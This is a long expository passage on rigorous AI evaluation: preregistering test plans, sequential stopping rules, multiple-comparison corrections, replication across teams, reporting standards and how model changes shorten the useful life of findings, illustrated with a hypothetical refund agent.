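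When the confidence interval includes the danger threshold, METR lets evaluators either treat the model as above the threshold or run more tests until the whole interval lies below it, with a correction for stopping as soon as it does. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough to cover later improvements. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their result.

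METR called the elicitation guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. It labelled the whole set of resources version 0.1 and planned numbered updates, but no later version appears to have replaced it. The protocol allows a small team about a month and a few million dollars, while users and other developers may keep improving a released model's tools for years. Evaluators should therefore date any claim that a model cannot do a task, and test the claim again when better harnesses appear.

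## Fixing the test plan before the first run

Held-out tasks keep the makers from fitting the refund agent to the test, but they can still decide what counts as a success after seeing the results. Suppose they hope to announce a 99% success rate, and the frozen agent attempts 300 held-out refund requests. It handles 288 correctly, pays 3 wrong refunds and crashes on 3 requests. On the other 6 it pays the right refund but also changes the customer's delivery address. If every problem counts as a failure, the success rate is 96%. Leaving the crashed requests out of the total raises it to 97%. If the makers then decide that the test was only about refunds, the 6 requests with changed addresses count as successes and the rate reaches 99%.

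They could defend each of these decisions. They could also report only simple refunds, compare the agent with a weak older version, or stop the test after a run of successes.

In 2013 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the "garden of forking paths" and pointed out that it can arise even when people run only one analysis. The makers may calculate a single success rate in good faith. But if a rival's agent had changed the six addresses, they might well have counted those runs as failures. Their choice of how to count the runs depended on the data, so their score will tend to be too high.

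### How far the choices can move a result

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) illustrates the problem with an experiment that measured whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to guess closer to a number one has just seen. The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and a sensible answer, three ways of mentioning the number, five questions and two rules for outliers. These choices give 2,430 versions of the experiment, each of which a researcher could reasonably have run and reported.

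On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the models' scores ranged from below 0, meaning they moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore report strong anchoring, none, or the reverse by choosing which model to report. Reporting several models doesn't solve the problem, because there are 84 ways to choose three models out of nine, and a researcher could pick three that agree and make the result look robust.

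Some of this spread reflects real differences between models and questions, and a careful study would average over the five questions instead of reporting one. Vaccaro offers the experiment only as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models anchor. It still shows that a reader can learn little from one result without knowing how the researcher chose that version of the experiment.

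### What a plan records

Preregistration means making a dated record of the hypotheses, configuration, tasks and planned analysis before the results exist. Vaccaro proposes a template for experiments on AI agents. It starts with the exact model version, such as `gpt-4-0125-preview` instead of "GPT-4", and the date of access, since a provider can change a model without renaming it. Researchers then copy in the prompts word for word, because small changes in wording can affect the results. They also record settings such as temperature, and the budget, including limits on tokens, time and retries.

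The next item is the pilot history, which covers how many prompts and models the researchers tried and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Trying fifteen prompts first is legitimate, but readers need to know about it because the researchers may have kept the one that gave the answer they expected.

The plan then names the main measure and the statistical test. If a language model grades the answers, the plan also gives its version and prompt. It specifies rules for excluding refusals and unreadable answers, and which result would support the claim. Researchers who intend to compare several prompts or models list and report them all. They can adapt the test to early results if they write the rule beforehand, for example that they will switch to harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%. Finally, they confirm that data collection hasn't begun.

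A short plan for the refund agent could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent makes the correct refund decision and no other change to the account, on the first attempt and without human review, for at least 99% of English-language refund requests in November |
| Configuration | The version frozen on 1 November, with its model version, prompt, tools and settings attached; at most 40 steps and five minutes per request |
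| Pilot history | 14 prompts and three models, tried on 250 older requests |
| Tasks and runs | 473 requests drawn at random from those that arrive from 2 to 30 November; one run each, on a copy of the customer's account |
| Grading | Two employees agree on the right outcome before the run; a third checks the final state of every account |
| Crashes | Repeat a run only if the test computer fails before the agent receives the request, up to ten times in total; every other crash or timeout is a failure |
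| Pass mark | At most one failure |
| Stopping | After 473 runs or at the second failure |
| Publication | The result and every repeated run, whether or not the agent passes |

The plan covers only November, because nobody can draw a random sample of requests from later months. It uses the number of requests and the pass mark from the 99% test that allows one failure. The makers can stop at the second failure, because later results couldn't change the outcome, but they can't stop early to announce a pass.

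The rule on crashes resembles the one in *EnvOS* (2026), which tested agents that operate computers while conditions change around them. *EnvOS* allowed runs to be replaced if they failed because of the model's provider, but only from a fixed reserve of two per condition and six per block of tests. A run that used up its allowed actions counted as a failure. When the planned change never happened, *EnvOS* counted the run as a failure in one workflow and replaced it in another. Either choice is defensible, which is a good reason to make it before seeing which agents it favors.

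### When to stop

Suppose the makers compare a new version of the agent with the old one, and the two are equally good. If they test for a difference once, after 500 requests, at the 5% significance level, they have a 5% chance of wrongly finding one. If they test after every 100 requests and stop as soon as the result is significant, the chance rises to about 14%. With ten equally spaced tests, it is about 19%. Peter Armitage and colleagues published these calculations in 1969. Five tests on separate data would give a 23% chance, but five repeated tests give a lower one because each includes all the earlier data.

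Group-sequential tests solve this by setting a stricter threshold for each planned check. With five checks, Pocock's method (1977) requires a p-value (the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the versions were equally good) below about 1.6% at every check, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. O'Brien and Fleming's method (1979) makes early stopping very hard but allows about 4.1% at the last check. To keep the same chance of detecting a real difference, the makers would need to plan for about 23% more requests with Pocock's method and 3% more with O'Brien and Fleming's. Pocock's test often stops sooner when the difference is large. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) applies it to language models, which evaluators usually test in batches.

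Other methods allow a check after every task. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, updated as results arrive, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to stop testing a model once its accuracy is known precisely enough.

Many of these methods use imaginary bets, and the makers could test their 99% claim this way. A gambler starts with one unit of money. Each success multiplies the money by 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.0091, and each failure divides it by ten. If the agent's true success rate is 99%, the gains and losses balance on average, because 0.99 × 1.0091 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses on average. In either case, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most one in twenty, however long the test continues.

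The makers can therefore stop and claim 99% as soon as the gambler has 20 units. An agent that never fails needs 332 successes to get there, compared with 299 in a fixed-length test, and each failure adds about 254 more. But one or two unlucky runs no longer make a good agent fail the test. An agent with a true success rate of 99.9% will eventually pass, after about 445 requests on average. The makers still have to fix the multipliers in advance and draw the requests at random.

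In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) apply this kind of betting to leaderboards. They simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and checked the ranking 200 times along the way. Standard methods, which assume a single check, wrongly ranked one model above another at some point in 30% to 51% of simulations, depending on the statistical test. The betting method did so in 1.6%.

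It can also save a lot of computing. On real results from 395 models, it established which were in the top three on the MMLU benchmark with 6.2% of the full set of runs, since most models were clearly far from the top. The drawback is that early on it has less power than a single planned check, which can confirm more differences at that stage.

### Several main measures

A plan with several main measures gives an agent several chances to pass by luck. Suppose the makers will declare success if the agent reaches 99% on any one of three measures: correct refunds, correct order changes, or correct answers about policy. If its true rate on each is 99% and the results are independent, it has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three tests at the 5% level.

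The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of measures, so with three measures, each must pass at 1.67%. For a test that allows no failures, this raises the number of requests needed per measure from 299 to 408. Holm's 1979 method gives the same protection with more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% ÷ 3, the next with 5% ÷ 2 and the largest with 5%, stopping at the first that doesn't pass. If the p-values are 1.2%, 2% and 4%, all three measures pass under Holm's method, but only the first passes under Bonferroni.

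No correction for using several measures is necessary if the agent has to pass all of them, because extra requirements make a false pass less likely, though they also make it harder for a good agent to pass. Makers who combine several measures with repeated checks need methods that handle both, such as those in *Multiple Hypothesis Tests Controlling Generalized Error Rates for Sequential Data* (2014).

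*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for banks and other financial firms. It proposes a profile for each agent, a document that states what the agent may do, under which controls, and how well it performed in tests. Before the runs, the firm sets the minimum acceptable results, called floors, and the agent must meet all of them. An agent that fails a safety floor gets no profile, however high its average result.

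For the refund agent, one floor might be that no money goes to the wrong customer. Testing can't prove an error rate of zero; 473 runs without such an error show only that it happens in fewer than about 0.6% of requests.

### Preregistered tests in practice

In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) reported four preregistered studies of automatic prompt search. The first two tested, among other things, whether searched prompts beat a simple setting in which the model answers without first reasoning at length. Before running any model on the final test questions, Xu and Chen fixed the models, questions, scoring and 65 main comparisons. They also set rules for each verdict, corrected for the number of comparisons in each group. The simple setting counted as "not meaningfully worse" only if the interval for the difference excluded any deficit of 5 points or more.

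For a small model tuned on ageing research, the simple setting was not meaningfully worse than any of four searched prompts. For a larger general model, two searched prompts beat it by 34 points, but Xu and Chen found no detectable difference between those two prompts and the best fixed answer, given without reading the question. On questions about whether a person would survive ten years, the model had learned to answer "Yes" almost every time.

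The fixed answer wasn't one of that study's main comparisons, so the researchers reported the finding as a description and wrote a third plan to test whether it would recur. It didn't recur on sentences from financial news, the benchmark where the plan allowed a firm verdict. All four searched prompts beat the fixed answer there by at least 14 points. The pattern did seem to recur on a set of forecasting questions, but the researchers gave no verdict because the set had only 977 test questions and their rule required 1,000.

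The fourth study shows how much a strict plan can weaken a study's claims. The plan required Xu and Chen to store digital fingerprints of every request before the first run on the replication questions, but they stored each one just before its own run. Under their rules, any deviation reduced all the study's results to descriptions, and they applied this rule even though the change affected none of the numbers. They also disclosed that they adopted this strict reading only after seeing the results.

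Xu and Chen say that freezing their plans protected the rules from later changes but did not rule out tuning to particular models, since the models were already available when they wrote the plans. They also knew the earlier results when they planned the later studies. Only the fourth plan has an independent date, from a public registry, while the dates of the first three come from the researchers' private records.

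Evidence that the plan came before the first run is often weak. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark about Norwegian law, published its plan less than 13 minutes before the first logged attempt to run a model. It published the list of models only after the runs and later reported 13 deviations from the plan. *Scientific Agents* (2026) relies on a timestamp from the researchers' own computer, dated about 35 minutes before the first main run. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) has a digital fingerprint of its plan but no entry in a public registry. A fingerprint can show that a file hasn't changed since the fingerprint was recorded, but it doesn't by itself show when that was.

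Researchers often have to change their plans, and a good record lets readers judge whether the results influenced the change. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) groups its deviations from the plan by what the researchers had seen when they made each one. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), the researchers dropped one agent after a pilot in which it never showed the failure they were studying. They followed a rule they had written beforehand, but still reported the change as a deviation.

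### Objections to preregistration

The economist John Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration is worth much when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. They argue that it made sense for expensive studies because the cost discouraged researchers from trying many versions. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to try many versions and harder to see that someone has, so a plan matters more. Publishing the code doesn't solve the problem, because it lets others repeat the final version without revealing the earlier ones.

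Models may also change faster than researchers can write plans. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to use this. Researchers choose their method using current models, register it, and run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so they can't have tuned the method on that model. In the ten months the study covered, the average wait would have been 14.5 days.

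Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks where the correct finding was "no effect". In one, language models judged which of two days of eating had fewer calories, though neither day was lower on average. The team tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73% of cases on the calorie task and 74% on the other task. In the team's own preregistered test, the false effect disappeared in 6 of 7 cases.

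The 73% depends heavily on the definition of a false effect. On the calorie task, a model had to choose the second day at least 53 times in 100 for the effect to count. A model guessing at random would do this about 31% of the time, so about 69% of false effects would vanish on the next model by chance. Fewer would have passed under a stricter definition. The method also addresses a different question from the makers', which is about the agent they are selling. If they change its model, they can reuse the plan, but they have to run the test again.

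Researchers who preregister a plan can still explore, though some people worry that preregistration discourages this. They only have to label what they explored. In Xu and Chen's third study, the unexpected finding about fixed answers might have passed for a general rule without such a label.

Vague wording is a more serious problem. The plan for *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of published claims, set a margin of 2 percentage points but added in brackets "and at the claim's own margin when it states one". The researchers took this as a choice between two margins. 1 of 12 claims fell below the audit's threshold on one reading and 5 on the other. They chose the reading that gave 5, published a count of 4 after a further ruling, and withdrew that count ten days later. The final count was 1 of 11. Writing the analysis as a program and running it on invented results before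 freezing the plan would expose many such ambiguities.

Researchers can also run the whole experiment in secret, keep the version that works and then register it. Vaccaro's template has them disclose their pilots, but Vaccaro acknowledges that dishonest researchers can lie. Testing on requests that arrive after the freeze gives stronger protection, although the refund agent's makers could still run several agents in November and register only one. An outside tester who receives a single frozen version would prevent that.

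Psychology has the longest experience with preregistration outside medicine. In 2015, a large project repeated published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Preregistration spread partly in response. In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, which a journal accepts for publication after reviewing the plan and before the results exist. They found that 96% of the ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the Registered Reports.

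That difference can't be credited to the plans alone, because a journal that has already accepted a paper can't reject it for a disappointing result. Researchers may also choose this format for hypotheses they doubt. Vaccaro cites a 2024 comparison by Olmo van den Akker and colleagues as further support, but the preregistered studies in it had neither fewer positive results nor smaller effects than similar studies without a plan. They did have larger samples, and their researchers had more often calculated in advance how large a sample they needed.

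## Replication by other teams, on new tasks and over time

A plan written in advance protects a test from choices that depend on the results, but not from mistakes in the plan. If the refund agent's grader never notices a changed delivery address, the makers can follow their plan faithfully and still report too high a score. Replication, which means repeating the test, can expose such mistakes. Which ones it exposes depends on who repeats the test and what they change:

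| What the team repeats | What a different result may reveal |
|---|---|
| Its own test, with the same configuration and tasks | Luck in individual runs |
| Another team's test, working from the published description | Missing details, or choices the first team didn't know mattered |
| Another team's test, on new tasks from the same population | Tuning to the old tasks, leaked answers or an unusually easy sample |
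| The same test on a later model version | A change in the system |

A team that reruns its own test repeats any errors in it, and so does an outside team that uses the original harness and grader. Rebuilding both from the test's description is a stricter check, but it makes a different result harder to explain. A later version of an AI system is a different system, so even a very different score doesn't show that the first score was wrong.

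### When two results agree

Suppose another team draws 100 new requests from the same population and runs the same agent, which scored 80% the first time. Chance affects both scores, so the standard error of the difference between them is √(0.16 ÷ 100 + 0.16 ÷ 100), or 5.7 points. If nothing has changed, the second score should fall within about 11 points of the first, between 69% and 91%, in 95% of such pairs. A score of 74% is therefore consistent with the first, but a score of 60% is not, because a gap that large would arise by chance only about twice in 1,000 tries.

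This range is wider than the first score's confidence interval of 71% to 87%, which estimates the agent's true rate and doesn't account for chance in a second test. About one in six sound replications will score outside that interval, which people often use to judge whether a result has replicated. A larger second test narrows the range only a little, because the first score is still just as uncertain. With 1,000 new requests, the range is still 72% to 88%.

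If the team reuses the original 100 requests, the scores should be closer together than they would be on new requests. The agent whose failures are halfway between fixed and random should score between about 72% and 88%, so a score of 70% would be surprising on the original requests but not on new ones. Rerunning the same tasks checks only what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, not generalised accuracy.

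A score of 74% doesn't confirm much either, because it is compatible with anything from a rise of 6 points to a fall of 18. The teams would need about 800 requests in each test to have an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of more than 5 points when nothing has changed.

Researchers often use a poor criterion for replication, which is that the result was statistically significant both times. Suppose a rival's agent is known to succeed on 70% of requests, and two teams test a new agent on 100 requests each. The first team's score of 80 is significantly better than 70%, and the second team's score of 74 is not, so the replication appears to have failed, although the difference between the two scores could easily be due to chance. If each team had tested 1,000 requests and got the same percentages, both scores would be significantly better than 70%, and the replication would appear to have succeeded.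 But a gap of 6 points or more between tests of that size would arise by chance only about once in 700 tries, so something probably changed between the tests.

Because of the winner's curse, an impressive first result is likely to come out lower the second time, even if everyone was honest. Suppose the makers test ten versions of a system, all with a true success rate of 80%, and announce only the best score, which would average 86%. A team that saw a score of 86% and didn't know about the other nine versions would expect a second score between about 76% and 96%. Its score would fall below that range 13% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.

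Selection also affects which number a buyer should use. If nobody picked the first score for being high, the buyer can combine the two tests, which gives 154 successes in 200, or 77%, with an interval of about 71% to 83%. If the makers announced the version that scored highest on the first test, the second score alone is the better estimate.

### What another team needs

To rerun the refund agent's test, an outside team needs:

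- the exact model version, the company that hosted it and the date of the runs
- the prompts and tool descriptions, word for word
- the harness code, at a stated version
- the environment image, which is a copy of the software that the agent worked in
- the sampling settings and reasoning effort
- the budget of steps, time and tokens, and the number of attempts per task
- the list of tasks and the version of the grader
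- the logs of every run, including failures

Other teams can use the logs to regrade the test runs without paying to repeat them, and the logs may be all that remains once a provider withdraws the model. If the task is handling refunds, the logs also contain customers' personal details, so the system's developers may have to replace the customer accounts with invented ones or let an outside tester work on their premises.

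Published work often leaves out much of this list. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two scores on SWE-bench Verified that were about ten points apart for nominally the same model. The two reports had used different harnesses, and someone had since moved the version label on the official one. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite.

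They then audited twelve well-known benchmark papers, eight about agents and four about older tests in which a model answers questions or writes short programs. They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it disclosed each of the following: benchmark version, harness, model settings, costs and causes of failure. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and those about older tests averaged 0.66. Among the agent papers, AgentBench scored highest, at 0.70, and SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest, at 0.20.

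None of the eight agent papers reported what the runs cost, so readers can't tell whether a score came from one attempt or from the best of a thousand. None fully specified the environment either. Some gave the container image's tag, a label that its owner can later move to different software. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wanted the digest, a fingerprint calculated from the image's contents that changes if they change.

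The agent papers' average is lower mostly because of costs and the benchmark version. They suggest that scoring only those papers on the harness also contributed, but in their own table, leaving out the harness field lowers the agent average slightly, to 0.36.

One auditor did all the scoring in a single pass, and some scores were close calls. Changing three of them by half a point would move the agent average by less than 0.04, so the gap would remain. A larger limitation is the sample of twelve papers, all of which introduced benchmarks. The SWE-bench paper came out before most of the harnesses that people now use with the benchmark, and later reports of agents' scores may disclose more. A low score means that other people can't check the work from the paper and its code, not that the researchers were careless.

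Every zero in the audit was for an omission, not a false statement. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore think that having the harness write the details to a file after each run would help more than having reviewers ask for them later. They published a template and additions of about 30 lines for two existing harnesses. *Rollout Cards* (2026), which proposes another reporting standard, found a similar gap in software. None of 50 code repositories for testing or training models showed failures alongside the scores by default.

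Researchers can find some problems without new runs. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), researchers audited seven claims and assumptions behind their own study of how models describe a prompt's structure. Only one remained strongly supported, and they found every failure in data they already had.

### Official guidance

NIST released AI 800-2, its draft voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It divides the practices into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. For the reporting stage, NIST advises evaluators to give the uncertainty, share the details and data, consider publishing results for individual tasks, and qualify their claims. It lists releasing run transcripts as an emerging practice. I know of no final version,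 and guidance published in July by the international network of AI measurement institutes still cited the January draft. In November NIST opened a different draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until 22 February 2027. It concerns how much AI adds to what people can do.

The Princeton University researchers who commented on AI 800-2 asked NIST to make reliability a separate objective. They wanted NIST to require evaluators to run every task several times, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision. They also wanted evaluators to measure robustness and predictability, as their own study did, and to report the variation on each task and the worst outcomes as well as the average. Under these proposals, the makers couldn't present a score of 80 out of 100 from a single run as evidence of reliability.

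The researchers ran each task five times, which is enough to reveal many inconsistent tasks but not to support a strong claim about any single task, since five successes in a row show only that the success probability is above about 55%. They also want transcripts released, because these can reveal a wrong charge or a skipped identity check that the final score does not reflect. They warn that faulty answer keys especially distort measures of confidence, because an agent that is confident and right will look overconfident if the key is wrong.

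The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has written guidance for outside evaluators who use existing tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced it on 23 July, after a meeting in Seoul, as the network's first best-practice document. Under the guidance, evaluators should keep full logs of both the model and any model judge, and record the model version, provider, code version and settings. They should also label each log as a debugging, development or final run, which would help readers find discarded attempts. The guidance does not cover agent evaluations or the interpretation of results, though many of the practices apply to agents too.

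As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. This split suits large benchmarks better than small ones. With 100 refund requests, at most 30 would remain for the test. If the system succeeded on 24 of those 30, the interval would run from about 61% to 92%. To keep 299 requests for the test, the makers would need at least 1,000 in total.

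The network also warns that a hosting company may serve a model in a degraded state, such as with less precise numbers or a shorter memory. It advises evaluators to check that their early results are broadly consistent with the developer's scores and to investigate large differences. But it suggests doing this on the exploratory tasks and recommends only two to five of them, so the check could miss a large drop in performance. A model whose true success rate had fallen from 80% to 60% would still solve at least four tasks out of five about a third of the time. The check could also make a replication less independent. If evaluators look for bugs only when their score is lower than the developer's, and stop when the two match, they will tend to confirm whatever the developer reported.

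### When developers and outsiders get different scores

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. The released model solved about 10% when Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested it in April 2025. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computation or a different set of the problems. The released o3 was also a different version from the one OpenAI had tested in December. Both scores may have been accurate, but only Epoch AI's was for a model that customers could use.

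Developers also report different scores for the same model. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the tables of benchmark scores that four companies published with new models in early September 2026. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 75.4% in Anthropic's and Google's tables but 68.3% in Meta's. Google had copied Anthropic's number, so its table doesn't independently confirm the score.

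On another benchmark, AutomationBench, the differences were much larger:

| Model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Marie infers that the companies used different benchmark versions, harnesses, tools, budgets or scoring, but the tables don't contain enough detail to tell which. Meta gave both rival models higher scores than Anthropic did, so simple bias against competitors doesn't explain the difference. Both companies put Opus 5 ahead, so a buyer choosing between the two models would have reached the same decision from either table, but wouldn't have known whether to expect Opus 5 to succeed on a quarter of tasks or half.

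Developers sometimes dispute outside tests. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported that chatbots had repeated misinformation, Google objected that Full Fact had tested outdated Gemini models through a channel for software developers. Google said that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, the chatbot "consistently debunked" them. The configurations did differ, but Google ran its retest on a different product and after learning which claims had caused trouble. Full Fact pointed out that outsiders can't tell which version people are using in an app. Someone would have to run both versions on the original claims and on new ones to settle the dispute.

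### Models that change or disappear

A hosted model can change between two tests without notice. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. But every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor added numbers that were not prime and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", whatever the number. The fall in accuracy therefore reflected a change in the model's usual answer rather than a lost ability, though the change still mattered to any company whose software depended on the old behaviour. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to say in general whether the models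 were getting better or worse.

An independent developer has since designed a more sensitive check, described in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026). NinjaHawk first tried Claude Opus 5.5 four times on each of 2,336 questions. The model was either always right or always wrong on about 97% of them, so a small change in the model would hardly affect its score on those questions. NinjaHawk then chose 78 questions on which the model was inconsistent and ran them every day with a fixed harness. The model averaged 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten. No change reached the threshold NinjaHawk had set in advance. With a standard error of 1.8 points on each comparison, the test would probably have detected a change of 5 points on these questions but could easily have missed one of 2 points. The test also began more than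 two days after release and used only one way of accessing the model.

Providers also withdraw models, which makes an exact rerun impossible. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* reports that ten of the fifteen models named in the study were no longer available when queried on 17 August 2026. If a model's weights are public, another team can still run it on its own computers, though the software may differ from the original service. Teams can't do this for studies that depend on one company's hosted models. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) cites a review of more than 4,600 studies in clinical medicine in which ChatGPT and related OpenAI models made up about 66% of the models evaluated.

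### How long findings last

Even an accurate finding may soon be a poor guide to current models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they used the same set-up on every model, measured the size of the effect relative to the original, and fitted a trend over the models' release dates. They called a finding expired if the trend had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less by the end of September 2026.

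By this measure, 22 of the findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 (16%) persisted and 3 (6%) had grown stronger. Most of the expired findings described errors that newer models no longer make, such as miscounting letters or losing facts in the middle of a long document. In one 2023 study, for example, 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented any. Findings about models' preferences and judgement lasted better. Importantly for anyone who uses a model as a grader, the finding that model judges favour their own output grew stronger.

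A finding can expire while the problem it describes remains serious. Under the one-fifth rule, a finding that 55% of citations were fake could expire when the rate fell to 11%, which would still be far too high for a medical review. The trend also summarises many models, so an effect can expire while it remains strong in some of them. Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, many of them about weaknesses, so the 44% isn't an estimate for AI research in general, and the refund agent's makers can't use it to predict how long their success rate will last.

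Slow publication makes the problem worse. In a hand-picked sample of 40 publications, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) found that the newest model tested was typically about nine months old at publication. Journals cause only part of the delay. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) found that much of the difference between studies of newer and older models already existed at submission. It recommends that researchers report the date of their last evaluation.

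The delay does most harm when researchers generalise. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of a paper published in April 2026, which concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on certain exam questions. The researchers had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Their result may be accurate for GPT-4o, but it doesn't support a claim about generative AI in 2026.

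No one can assume that newer models have overcome an old failure. Reiter (2026), in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting*, discusses a study in which people using one of three language models identified a relevant medical condition at most 54% of the time. People who had no language model but could use a search engine did so 55% to 67% of the time. Newer models might well do better, but Reiter argues that somebody has to show it by experiment.

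When a finding doesn't hold on a new model, researchers can learn why by running the old model again on the original tasks. If the effect appears with the old model but not the new one, the change of model explains the difference. If the effect doesn't appear with the old model either, and the rerun was large enough, the finding was probably never sound, or the published description left out something important. If the old model is no longer available, researchers may still be able to find the reason in the logs. For example, anyone could find the flaw in the test of prime numbers by looking at the questions, regardless of which version of GPT-4 was tested.

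### When to test again

The refund agent's makers should repeat the full test when they change anything that could alter its decisions, including the model, the prompt, the tools and the refund policy. They should also test it on a new sample of requests when there is a new kind of customer or product, even if the agent stays the same. If they correct the grader, they can often regrade the old logs without running the agent again.

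For smaller changes, such as a new greeting, a paired comparison on a few hundred requests may be enough to rule out serious damage. But the makers can't keep renewing a 99% claim this way indefinitely, because losses too small to detect can add up over many changes.

The makers also need to check regularly for changes they didn't make. Suppose the agent has shown a 99% success rate, and an employee checks 300 randomly chosen requests each month. If the makers repeat the full test whenever seven or more fail, an agent still at 99% will cause a false alarm in about 3% of months. An agent that has fallen to 97% has about an 80% chance of triggering the full test in the first month. A fall to 98.5% would usually go unnoticed for much longer, so a company that can't tolerate such a fall has to check more requests.
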